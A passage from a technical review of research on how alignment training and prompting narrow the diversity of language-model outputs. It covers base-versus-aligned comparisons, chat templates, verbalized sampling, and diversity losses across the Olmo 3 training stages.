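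The size of the gap also depends on sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.6, on science and mathematics questions, Llama 3 70B had a branching factor of 1.31 as a base model and 1.28 after alignment. The low temperature had already removed most of the base model's alternatives.

Many of those alternatives were bad. On the same questions, when Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped discarding unlikely tokens, the base model's accuracy fell from 78% to 63.5%, while the aligned model's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Like most diversity metrics, the branching factor counts bad alternatives and trivial ones, such as "big" instead of "large". It shows that alignment concentrates probability, but not how many of the lost alternatives were useful.

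### Can one aligned answer replace several base answers?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) raised a different objection in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, which is that one aligned-model answer may include the content of several base-model answers. Per-input diversity would then fall even though readers had lost no options, as in the earlier example of an even-handed survey of the voting-age debate.

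Some of the evidence fits this account. The larger Tulu models that West and Potts tested gave a good spread of numbers within one answer, even though they kept returning to 7 when asked for one number at a time. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, more than a sixth of the answers offered several metaphors although the prompt asked for one. The objection is strong for advice and general information, where a developer who measures only similarity between answers could mistake thorough responses for a loss of ideas.

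This explanation cannot account for tasks that allow only one choice per answer, such as picking an integer or choosing where to hide in a game. The aligned models also concentrated on a few choices in these tasks, and lost in the games as a result. The same limitation applies when a user asks for one company name or one opening line for a story, since a list of ten options is not what the user asked for.

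The best way to tell these cases apart would be to pool all the answers from each model and count the distinct ideas in each pool. If ten base answers each make a different claim and ten aligned answers each make the same ten claims, both pools have an effective number of ten claims, so the aligned model has lost none. If the aligned answers only repeat the same three claims, it has lost seven. The method that Augenstein and colleagues used to count claims would suit this test, but all 27 systems they studied were aligned. Liu's clusters cannot settle the question because they group whole answers by wording.

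### Does alignment create the narrowing or reveal it?

The base models' slight bias toward 7 raises the question of whether alignment adds new tendencies or brings out existing ones. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the convergence is already present in base models and that alignment reveals and amplifies it.

They first looked for the training stage at which answers converge. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended queries from Jiang and colleagues' collection, using versions of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 from successive training stages. After SFT, the average similarity between answers to the same query was already above 0.7 for most queries. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly, and mostly the same queries produced the most similar answers at every stage.

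This rules out preference training as the sole cause of the similarity, but it is weak evidence about base models. The comparison left them out because they need different prompts to give coherent answers. The level of similarity is also hard to interpret, because Schaeffer and colleagues found scores of about 0.7 even between answers that expressed different ideas. Finally, the queries were a selective sample, known to produce similar answers.

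In other measurements, the loss of diversity is split differently between training stages. In Liu's test of Zephyr, SFT and DPO each lowered the number of clusters by about 0.6. Yang and colleagues found that SFT reduced the branching factor more than DPO did in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, but less in the 13-billion-parameter version.

Fortier and colleagues' training experiments are more informative because the researchers controlled the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned LoRA adapters for the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples of instructions and answers, none of which involved writing a metaphor, plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [something]". None of the 30 used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the comparisons the researchers expected. They then asked the trained model for 100 metaphors on each test topic.

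The model had learned only a format, but it favored one comparison for every topic except hope. Its metaphors for hope were more varied. The training data contained no metaphors on these topics, so the preferences must have come from the base model. With a less common format, "Like [something], [topic] is", the preferences were similar but weaker.

Next, the researchers tried to change the model's preferences by training it on one new metaphor per topic. In separate runs, the metaphor used the model's most frequent comparison, its second most frequent, its sixth most frequent, or an implausible one about food. The result depended on what the model already favoured. One example of the most frequent comparison raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. One example of the sixth most frequent left its share at between 1% and 12%.

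The model did not learn the food metaphors at all. After training on a sentence that began "Time is a sandwich", it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. After training on an example that compared nostalgia to a cupcake, it still wrote about photographs. The test prompts were the same as the training prompts, so a model that had memorised its examples would have reproduced them.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it, though their own follow-up limits that conclusion. When they repeated the implausible metaphor about time in the training data, the model learned it from five to seven copies in a set of roughly a thousand examples, or less than 1%. Developers who train a value into a model use far more repetition than this. If many of the preferred answers in Arora and colleagues' honesty set shared a stock phrase, the model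 could well learn the phrase along with the value. DPO is a different training method, so the threshold may differ, but a model could still pick up an odd habit that its base model lacked.

In the third experiment, which used no training, Fortier and colleagues asked three base models to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and the completions ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same text, so that it opened like an assistant's reply, the completions converged. The table shows the most common comparison for each topic and its share of 100 samples.

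| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

Placing three familiar metaphors before the prompt also made the completions converge. When Fortier and colleagues used examples about nature instead, the comparisons shifted toward mist, seeds and fog. The base models evidently had several clusters of likely answers, and the context affected which one dominated. The effect varies greatly in strength. It is clearest for time, while the most common comparison for nostalgia never reached a third of the samples.

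Yang and colleagues obtained a similar result by nudging a base model during its answer. The base version of Llama 3 70B wrote most of the text, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, a much smaller aligned model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, supplied one word. Most of these nudges came near the beginning of the answer. They reduced the base model's branching factor without changing its weights. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that alignment mainly steers a model toward openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's probabilities are already concentrated. However, the procedure intervenes where the base model is least certain, so some of the reduction may come from removing its widest branching points, regardless of the inserted word's style.

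The two experiments suggest a simple account. A base model has learned many kinds of text, and its answer to a prompt mixes them:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(kind | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, kind)

The sum runs over kinds of text, such as poems, forum posts and assistants' replies. In an invented example, a base model gives a 10% probability that the text is an assistant's reply. It describes time as a river in 87% of assistants' replies and 10% of all other text, or about 18% overall. If alignment makes the model treat every prompt as a request to an assistant, the share rises to 87%, although the probabilities within each kind of text haven't changed. In this sense alignment would only reveal a preference the base model already had, but a user who wants a fresh metaphor would get as little variety as if alignment had created it.

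If the account is right, an aligned model may still be able to produce the other kinds of text when given a suitable prompt. More varied SFT examples might then do little good, as Fortier and colleagues suggest, because even a well-chosen set can bring out the assistant's existing preferences.

This account is probably incomplete. Liu's three pairs lost very different amounts of diversity, and West and Potts found large differences among aligned models that all started from Llama 3.1. A shared base model cannot explain those differences, so the training recipe must also matter. Across the Llama versions that Fortier and colleagues tested, the dominant comparison sometimes changed between the base model, their fine-tuned model and Meta's instruct model. Recent base models may also have been trained on replies written by earlier chatbots, in which case the convergence that "Sure! Happy to help."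 brings out could partly come from those chatbots' alignment. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar in Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge than the other two.

Their evidence is also narrow, covering one kind of writing, five topics and, for the training experiments, one small base model fine-tuned on about a thousand examples. Commercial SFT sets are orders of magnitude larger. Nobody has examined the pretraining text for the source of the preferences, though a preliminary check by Fortier and colleagues found that how often a comparison appears in that text does not by itself predict convergence.

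### Chatbots and web search

A Copenhagen-led study by Augenstein and colleagues found that chatbots' claims became more varied over three years, so the findings above do not mean that chatbots have been getting steadily more uniform. The study covered 27 systems from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released from late 2022 to 2025. The researchers used the same 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay, for every topic. They then used software to group claims that entailed each other and calculated the effective number of different claims.

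That number rose from one generation to the next in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. This is compatible with the similarity that Jiang and colleagues reported, because they compared whole answers to the same prompt, while this study pooled claims from 200 prompts. A model that gave a predictable essay and a predictable speech could still score well if the two contained different facts.

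Web search was still 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, the most diverse model. The top 40 Google results for a topic contained an effective 3,110 different claims on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5. The researchers regard this difference as a minimum because their sample of web pages was less complete. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) described GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the averages imply a shortfall of about 16%.

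Giving a model search results before it answered raised the number of claims by about 70% on average. Larger models produced fewer different claims than smaller ones. West and Potts similarly found that the 70-billion-parameter models, including the base model, were worse than the 8-billion-parameter ones at picking single random numbers. Augenstein and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more and so repeat the same material.

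The additional claims represent some countries' accounts of themselves better than others. For eight countries, the researchers checked which of the models' claims also appeared in the English and local-language versions of Wikipedia. The claims matched the English version significantly better for five countries, and did not match the local version better for any.

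## How system prompts and chat formats affect diversity

When Augenstein and colleagues gave models search results, the number of different claims in their answers rose sharply, although the weights had not changed. Any text a model reads before it answers can change its output in this way, including the system prompt, the user's message and the markers that chat software puts around both.

### How a prompt changes the answers

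In the ideal case, an added instruction acts as a filter. Answers that break it drop to zero, and the others keep their relative sizes:

p(answer | prompt, instruction) = p(answer | prompt) / Σ p(allowed answer | prompt)

The sum is over all answers the instruction allows. The table shows two instructions applied to the invented aligned model that recommends hobbies to retirees.

| Answer | No instruction | "Indoor hobbies only" | "Anything but gardening" |
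|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| A walking group | 5% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Painting | 2% | 67% | 25% |
| Chess | 0.7% | 23% | 8.8% |
| Singing in a choir | 0.3% | 10% | 3.8% |
| Chance that two draws agree | 85% | 51% | 46% |

Both instructions make the output more varied because they exclude the dominant answer. The model before alignment had no dominant answer, and the indoor instruction makes its output less varied, raising the chance that two draws agree from 22.5% to about 36%. A specific instruction can therefore increase or decrease diversity, depending on which answers it removes. Real models filter answers less cleanly, since they sometimes ignore an instruction, and its wording can change the relative probabilities of the answers it allows.

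Developers use prompts to ask for three different things:

| Request | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| A value or role | "You are a candid adviser. Admit it when you are unsure." | The attitude behind every answer |
| A format | "Reply in one sentence that begins with the hobby." | The shape of every answer |
| Variety | "Give each user a suggestion that few others would get." | The content, from one answer to the next |

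Only the last is meant to affect variety, but the other two can also affect it. The clearest evidence is about a format that most users never see.

### The chat template

Chat software wraps each message in a template, a set of special tokens that mark where the system prompt, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin. Developers use the same tokens during post-training, so the model learns to respond as an assistant when they appear. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself makes answers more alike.

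One experiment used the instruction "Please generate a random news" to collect 1,024 headlines, first with the full template and then with the instruction alone. Nearly all the headlines generated with the template were about science, while the instruction alone produced headlines about sports, health, politics and other subjects.

Yun and colleagues then compared the two formats on nine tasks, including explanations, stories and book recommendations, using five aligned models with at most 8 billion parameters. The plain prompt gave more diverse answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of short everyday stories, it doubled the average embedding distance between Llama 3 8B's completions, from 0.19 to 0.38. The gap also appeared at every size of Qwen3 they tried. They define their scores for news, travel and book topics as normalised entropy, which cannot exceed 1, but many of the reported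 values do, so it seems safest to use these scores only to rank the conditions.

Raising the temperature increased diversity in both formats, but by much less with the template, so the loss persisted at high temperatures.

To find out which part of the template was responsible, Yun and colleagues removed it in steps:

- **Full template:** the real markers for system, user and assistant.
- **Fake template:** the same layout, with meaningless markers in place of the real ones.
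- **Minimal dialogue:** no special tokens, only the plain words "user" and "assistant".
- **Plain prompt:** the instruction alone.

Replacing the real markers with fake ones increased diversity only a little. Minimal dialogue increased it more, but answers were still much less diverse than with the plain prompt. The special tokens therefore can't be the whole cause, since two ordinary words that suggest a conversation were enough to narrow the answers. The template also lowered the entropy of the next token, especially near the start of the answer. This fits the earlier finding that an assistant-style opening makes even a base model's completions more alike.

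Removing the template can also make answers worse. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama base model on chat-formatted examples and tested it with and without the template. Without it, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 39% to 24%, and the score for following precise instructions fell from 31% to 16%. The model also had a lower win rate without the template on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 general questions. Its programming score rose from 16% to 30%, perhaps because the problems already had a clear structure. Some of the extra diversity in the main experiment may come from worse answers, since the researchers did not filter by quality before measuring diversity.

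Much of the drop in scores seems to come from using a format the model was not trained on. When the researchers fine-tuned another copy on the same examples without chat markers, and prompted it the same way, it scored 44% in mathematics and 31% on instructions, but only 13% in programming. It was also more diverse than the templated model on eight of the nine tasks. Two milder remedies, picking at random among several chat templates and mixing unformatted text into the training data, did little.

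The finding explains a loss of diversity that most developers cannot easily undo. Commercial chat services generally add the chat template themselves, so only someone who runs an open model can leave it out.

### Asking for creativity

An alternative is to keep the template and ask for more creative answers. Yun and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model, and the results were inconsistent. Travel recommendations became more varied than under the plain prompt, and news topics became almost as varied. Stories barely changed. Book recommendations became much less varied, with the score falling from 2.15 to 0.95.

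In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) gave six aligned models of roughly 7 billion parameters thousands of story openings, with the instruction "Please continue the following story". Here too, adding "and be as creative as possible" made little difference to the variety of vocabulary, grammar or meaning. However, they measured across-input diversity, which compares stories from different openings, so the test does not show whether the added phrase would make several continuations of the same opening more varied.

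NoveltyBench tests per-input diversity more directly. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro answer each of the benchmark's 100 handwritten prompts eight times. In one condition, a system prompt described the model as "a producer of unique answers" that tries to tell every user something novel. In another, the researchers reworded the user's request before each answer. Both methods increased diversity only marginally.

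One likely reason is that the model generates each response independently, with no record of what it told other users. It therefore can't select answers it hasn't already given, only answers that seem unusual in general. If the hobby model is asked to be original and recommends beekeeping 90% of the time, its suggestion is less conventional, but about 900 of every 1,000 retirees will still get the same one.

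Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, varied the strength of the request. They asked seven models from different developers for creative uses of five everyday objects, such as a fork, and gave 102 people the same task. They measured the embedding distance between lists from different models and between lists from different people.

| System prompt | Mean distance |
|---|---|
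| A helpful assistant | 0.459 |
| A robot whose answers are bland and soulless | 0.492 |
| A creative, imaginative assistant | 0.503 |
| The creative assistant, promised $200 for the top score on a creativity test | 0.576 |
| People | 0.738 |

Wenger and Kenett describe the improvement as slight, although the strongest prompt closed about two-fifths of the gap between models and people, more than the other experiments suggest. But the request for bland answers also increased the distance between answers, by nearly as much as the ordinary request for creativity. Some of the gain may therefore come from replacing a very familiar system prompt with a less familiar one, regardless of its instructions. The experiment compared different models with each other, so it is more relevant to someone who consults several chatbots than to someone who asks the same one repeatedly.

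### Showing the model its earlier answers

A model can avoid repeating itself much more easily if its previous answers are in the prompt. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested this with in-context regeneration, where they asked for a different answer each time and kept all the earlier answers in the conversation. For the retiree, the first request would be "Suggest one hobby for someone who has just retired". After the model suggested gardening, the next message would be "Suggest a different hobby", and so on.

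This was the most successful of the methods tested. All three models roughly matched the diversity of eight human writers, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher than the writers on utility, which also takes quality into account. The writers were the researchers themselves, all from one institution, so a broader group would probably have set a higher standard.

The method works like the "anything but gardening" filter, applied again after each answer, so it can only help from the second answer onward. If a thousand retirees each ask once in separate conversations, they will still mostly hear about gardening. To vary the suggestions across users, a developer could generate a list of hobbies in advance and have software pick one for each user, or put recent suggestions into the system prompt with an instruction to avoid them. Regeneration also takes one call per answer, and each call must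 wait for the previous one.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

A faster option is to request several answers at once. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, added a further step, which was to have the model write a probability beside each answer. A prompt for the hobby example might read:

"Suggest five hobbies for someone who has just retired. Give each one a probability, and sample at random from the full distribution."

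If the user needs only one suggestion, software can pick one of the five at random, either with equal chances or weighted by the stated probabilities. A developer who wants less common answers can ask the model for ones with a probability below 10%. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering this threshold increased diversity.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues explain that the method works because a narrowed model gives the most typical response to each kind of request. When asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke, but when asked for a distribution of jokes, it gives a spread that may resemble the one in the base model's training text. To check this, they had Claude 4 Sonnet list US states with probabilities and averaged ten trials. The averaged probabilities were close to how often the states appear in a large public collection of training text. When asked directly for a state, models kept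 returning to a few, such as California and Texas. The formal argument assumes that the model always gives the same response to a given prompt, which real models rarely do, so it is better read as an intuition than as a proof about them.

For creative writing, the researchers used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes and collected 30 answers per prompt. They tested models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of asking for one answer at a time. They also had people rate pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

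| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems, and the plain list barely helped for stories.

Verbalized sampling also recovered some of the diversity that training had appeared to remove. On the poetry task, the base model behind the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 had a diversity score of 45.4%. When the researchers asked for one poem at a time, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30% at each stage. The weights evidently still held at least some of the missing variety, which a different prompt could elicit.

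Generating several answers takes more time and tokens than generating one, which matters if the user will only read one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also saw quality fall when they asked for too many answers at once, and the basic version of the method lowered quality more in smaller models than in larger ones. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Having the model reason step by step before writing its list gave better results, and in the larger models quality was higher than with direct prompting.

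A later comparison casts doubt on whether the probabilities are needed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, asked Llama 8B and GPT-4o to list every answer they could, with and without a probability for each. They measured diversity coverage, which is the total quality score of all the different answers divided by the best possible total. On NoveltyBench's handwritten prompts, with 50 answers per prompt, adding probabilities lowered coverage from 10.0% to 9.2% for Llama and from 11.0% to 8.7% for GPT-4o. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, probabilities helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o.

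The two studies differ in their models, their metrics and the length of the lists they requested, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Most of the benefit on short answers seems to come from asking for a list. A developer could reasonably start with a plain list and add probabilities if a test on their task shows a gain. That gain seems most likely for longer creative writing.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also measured how much the list format itself worsens results. For each of a set of real user requests, they collected 50 answers by asking for one at a time, two at a time, or as many as possible. The averages below are for a model picked at random from 18 open models.

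| Request | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality (1 to 10) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

The number of different answers doubled while average quality fell by about a quarter. On the handwritten prompts, answers in the long lists were about a third as long as single answers, and those near the end of a list were worse than those near the beginning. This is probably a good trade for a brainstorming tool, but it is a poor one for someone who wants a single well-developed story.

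### Personas and other changes between calls

A developer can change the prompt from call to call. Two of the techniques listed in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) do this. *String Seed of Thought* inserts random strings to give the model a source of randomness, and another technique prompts the model in several languages.

Personas change the content of the request more directly. One call might begin "You are a retired bus driver who sings in a choir", and the next "You are a former nurse who plays chess in the park". If the personas favour different hobbies, the combined answers will be varied, but a list of only keen gardeners would not help. The developer supplies much of this variety by choosing the personas. It is across-input diversity, because each prompt is different, and the answers under any one persona may be as narrow as before.

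An experiment on simulated conversations suggests that personas alone may not be enough to reproduce the variety of human behavior. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. A model played the person being persuaded, with a persona matched to the original participant, while GPT-4.1 played the persuader. Even with these personas, direct prompting produced a spread of donations unlike the human one. The spread moved closer to the human pattern when the researchers had the model propose several replies with probabilities at each turn and drew one of them. Prompted this way, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on such conversations.

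The experiment did not include a condition without personas, so it cannot show how much the personas contributed. The bland robot in Wenger and Kenett's study is also a persona, and it increased the variation between models a little, but every model received the same one. The usual recommendation is to give one model many different personas. Neither study tests this by comparing the pooled answers with those from an ordinary prompt.

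### Results from 2026 models

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the studies of chat templates and story prompts used small models. The newest results come from Liu, Xu and colleagues, who tested the request for all possible answers on several commercial models from early 2026. They again collected 50 answers to each real user query.

| Model | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality | Coverage |
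|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.2 | 5.0 | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.7 | 4.4 | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 4.7 | 21.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |

About half of the commercial models' answers were repeats, even though the models were prompted to give as many answers as possible. OLMo 2 1B, a tiny open model, gave far more distinct answers and had the highest coverage, but its average quality was much lower. Newer models have since replaced these commercial ones, and the study did not test them with verbalized sampling or personas.

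The commercial models gave only about seven answers per call, so the researchers had to make several independent calls to reach 50. Many of the repeats probably came from overlap between these separate lists. If so, it would be better to ask for more answers in the same conversation, where the earlier ones remain in the model's context. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this on their 2025 models with questions that have many correct answers, requesting 20 answers with probabilities at a time until they had 100. This method covered more of the correct answers than any other they tried, and almost all the answers listed were still correct.

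## Where fine-tuning loses diversity

Prompting can recover some of the variety that an aligned model rarely shows, but models lose much of their variety during training. Much of the evidence about when this happens comes from the Olmo models, whose creators released saved copies from every stage of training.

### One base model, three training lines

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. The tasks included summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. One version was the base model, and the other 12 came from three lines of training:

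- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data contained about 2.3 million worked answers from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
- **Instruct** answers directly. It went through the same stages, but with about 2.2 million SFT examples from other sources, including three of OpenAI's GPT models.
- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its six versions differ in what the training rewarded and how long it lasted.

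The table shows how much each stage changed the mean embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt. Each change is a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over all 15 tasks.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models lost about the same amount of diversity, but at different stages. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were about as diverse as 3.4 completely different answers, compared with about 1.8 for 16 answers from either finished model.

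### Supervised fine-tuning

A model trained on uniform example answers learns to give uniform answers. Suppose two teacher models each recommend gardening to 90% of retirees. A model that imitates them perfectly will do the same. If a third of the examples instead came from a teacher that recommends gardening to only 30% of retirees, the model would recommend it to 70%.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss to its SFT answers, which came from only two teachers with related training. SFT removed 45% to 80% of the base model's diversity on every task. The loss tended to be larger on easy problems with one dominant method. After SFT, Think solved 92% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and kept 36% of the base model's diversity on them. It solved half of the harder geometry problems and kept 54%.

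Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Training on Instruct's examples then raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks. The table still lists this stage as a loss (−38) because it compares every stage with the base model.

The recovery suggests that more varied sources help, but the experiment did not isolate their effect, because Instruct's examples also left out the reasoning and covered other kinds of task, such as calling software functions. The GPT models among the examples' sources all come from one company, so the data may not have been very varied. A cleaner test would keep the prompts fixed and change only the number of teacher models.

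Some of the recovered variety was also of little use. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the Think SFT model's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles to the reference summaries 97% of the time, but preferred the Instruct SFT model's only 20% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value diversity to use several teacher models with different training rather than just one or two. That seems sensible, although their results can't show how many teachers are enough.

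### DPO

Think had already lost most of its diversity before DPO, which had little further effect and slightly raised diversity on three mathematics and programming tasks. Instruct had more diversity left, and DPO removed more than a third of it, a loss equal to 23% of the base model's diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the starting model explains the difference. If a model's answers are already similar, the preferred and rejected answers in a training pair are both close to what it would normally write, so training on them changes little. If its answers still vary, DPO makes the less common ones even less likely.

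Whether quality improved as diversity fell depended on the task. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, DPO removed 53% of the base model's diversity, and the judge's preference for Instruct's summaries rose from 20% to 95%. Many of the lost summaries were probably bad. But on algebra problems, DPO removed 42% of the base model's diversity, and accuracy fell from 56% to 51%.

### Why story-writing experiments disagree

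An earlier experiment found that DPO reduced diversity the most. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) tested each training stage of two older models, OLMo 0724 and OLMo 2, on 53 writing prompts from Reddit. Each prompt had 50 stories by human writers. The models continued each human story from its first 20 tokens, which gave 50 model-written stories per prompt.

One of the study's metrics, Recall, measures how many of the human stories fall within the region of embedding space that the model's stories cover. Recall fell most steeply at the DPO stage, as did MAUVE, which also compares model text with human text but combines quality and diversity in one score. SFT had a smaller effect, and RLVR had little.

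Karouzos and colleagues took their story prompts from the same Reddit collection, so the task does not explain the disagreement. On those prompts, SFT removed 56% of the base model's diversity in Think and 49% in Instruct, while DPO removed 6% and 9%.

The training data and starting points differ. Olmo 3's Instruct line inherited the effects of Think's SFT, and the older models did not. On average over all tasks, the Think and Instruct lines lost diversity at different stages even though the metric and sampling settings were the same, so the data and starting point can evidently shift the loss by themselves. On stories, though, both lines lost most at SFT, and differences in measurement may matter more there:

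- **Comparison with people:** Recall and MAUVE compare model stories with human ones across all prompts. A model whose stories differ from each other but share an un-human style could score badly on both. Peeperkorn and colleagues' measures of variety within each prompt declined at every stage, and the sharp drop at DPO appeared in the comparisons with human stories.
- **Openings:** The 50 human openings gave the models some variety to start from. Yang and colleagues found that alignment narrows the beginning of an answer most, so the openings may have hidden part of the loss from SFT.
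- **Temperature:** Peeperkorn and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6. A lower temperature exaggerates any preference that SFT creates, which could leave less variety for DPO to remove.

The size of a measured loss also depends on the baseline. In Zhang, Yu and colleagues' poetry test, SFT reduced diversity more than twice as much as DPO when both were measured against the base model, but each stage roughly halved the diversity of the model it started from.

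### Reinforcement learning in Olmo 3

In the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, Think regained an average of 4% of the base model's diversity, mainly in programming and summaries, while Instruct lost another 5%. Both lines used the same reinforcement learning method, without a KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that Think had too little diversity left to lose much more, while Instruct still had some to lose. The clearest loss was on GSM8K, where Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity during this stage.

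RL-Zero seems to preserve diversity much better, though the amount varied somewhat with the type of reward. The version rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and one rewarded for writing code that works kept 88%.

Most RL-Zero models had not improved much, however. They answered between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They may have kept their variety largely because the training changed them so little.

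One version did improve greatly at programming after longer training on code, solving 66.5% of the HumanEval problems on the first try. Its programs were as varied overall as the base model's, but its correct programs were less varied, with a mean distance of 0.07 between them, compared with 0.12 for the base model. The comparison between correct programs is rough because the base model wrote few of them.

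### Turning off the written reasoning

Think might give similar answers because its reasoning leads to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of each reply, so that Think had to answer without reasoning first.

Diversity barely changed on most tasks. On GSM8K, the mean distance between answers rose from 0.051 to 0.052, while accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the model's weights rather than the format of its replies.

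Summaries are an exception to that conclusion. On all three summarisation tasks, the distance roughly doubled without the reasoning. For Reddit posts it rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse. The share preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 12.5%, so much of the added variety was probably not useful.

The test rules out one easy remedy, but other prompts may still work, as verbalized sampling did for Tulu 3's poems.

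### Lost mistakes and lost alternatives

Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers alone on six tasks, to find out how much of the lost diversity was only incorrect answers. The table gives the share of the loss that remained among correct answers.

| Task | Loss among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57% to 64% |
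| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programs (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval came from programs that didn't work, while most of the variety lost on IFEval came from answers that had followed the instructions. The MBPP figure is doubtful because the average distances reported for the finished Think and Instruct models imply a share above 60%.

The loss of variety also affects majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling several solutions to a problem and returning the most frequent final answer. Voting works well if the mistakes are scattered and the correct solutions agree. With 16 samples per GSM8K problem, it raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, from 56% to about 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%.

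Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to its near-identical answers, which provide almost no independent evidence. But Think also had little room to improve, since no version of Olmo 3 found a correct answer to more than 97% of the problems in 16 tries. A single answer from Think was still more accurate than a vote among 16 answers from the base model.

Their comparison on algebra problems is more convincing because the two models had similar accuracy. The Think model without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both solved about 49% of the problems on the first try. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

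Voting lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, because the models' most frequent answer was often the misconception.

### Questions about contested values

PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from many countries, contains questions on which people's values differ. Think and Instruct each kept 22% of the base model's diversity on these questions. SFT accounted for most of the loss, removing 75% in Think and 65% in Instruct. The RL-Zero models kept 95% on average.

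Karouzos and colleagues argue that two teachers cannot represent the range of perspectives that contested questions require. This is plausible, but both lines lost just as much diversity on one set of news summaries, so the loss is not limited to contested questions. The base model's answers were also often poor, and a judge preferred Think's in 94% of comparisons.

These questions have no answer key, so the researchers could not separate lost viewpoints from reduced rambling as they had for mathematics. The logical measure gives a small hint. Instruct's answers to the same question agreed with each other slightly more often than they contradicted each other, and Think's did the reverse. A developer who uses SFT to teach a value such as honesty should read several answers to such questions before and after training, because an average over many tasks could hide a loss of viewpoints.

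### RLVR and repeated attempts

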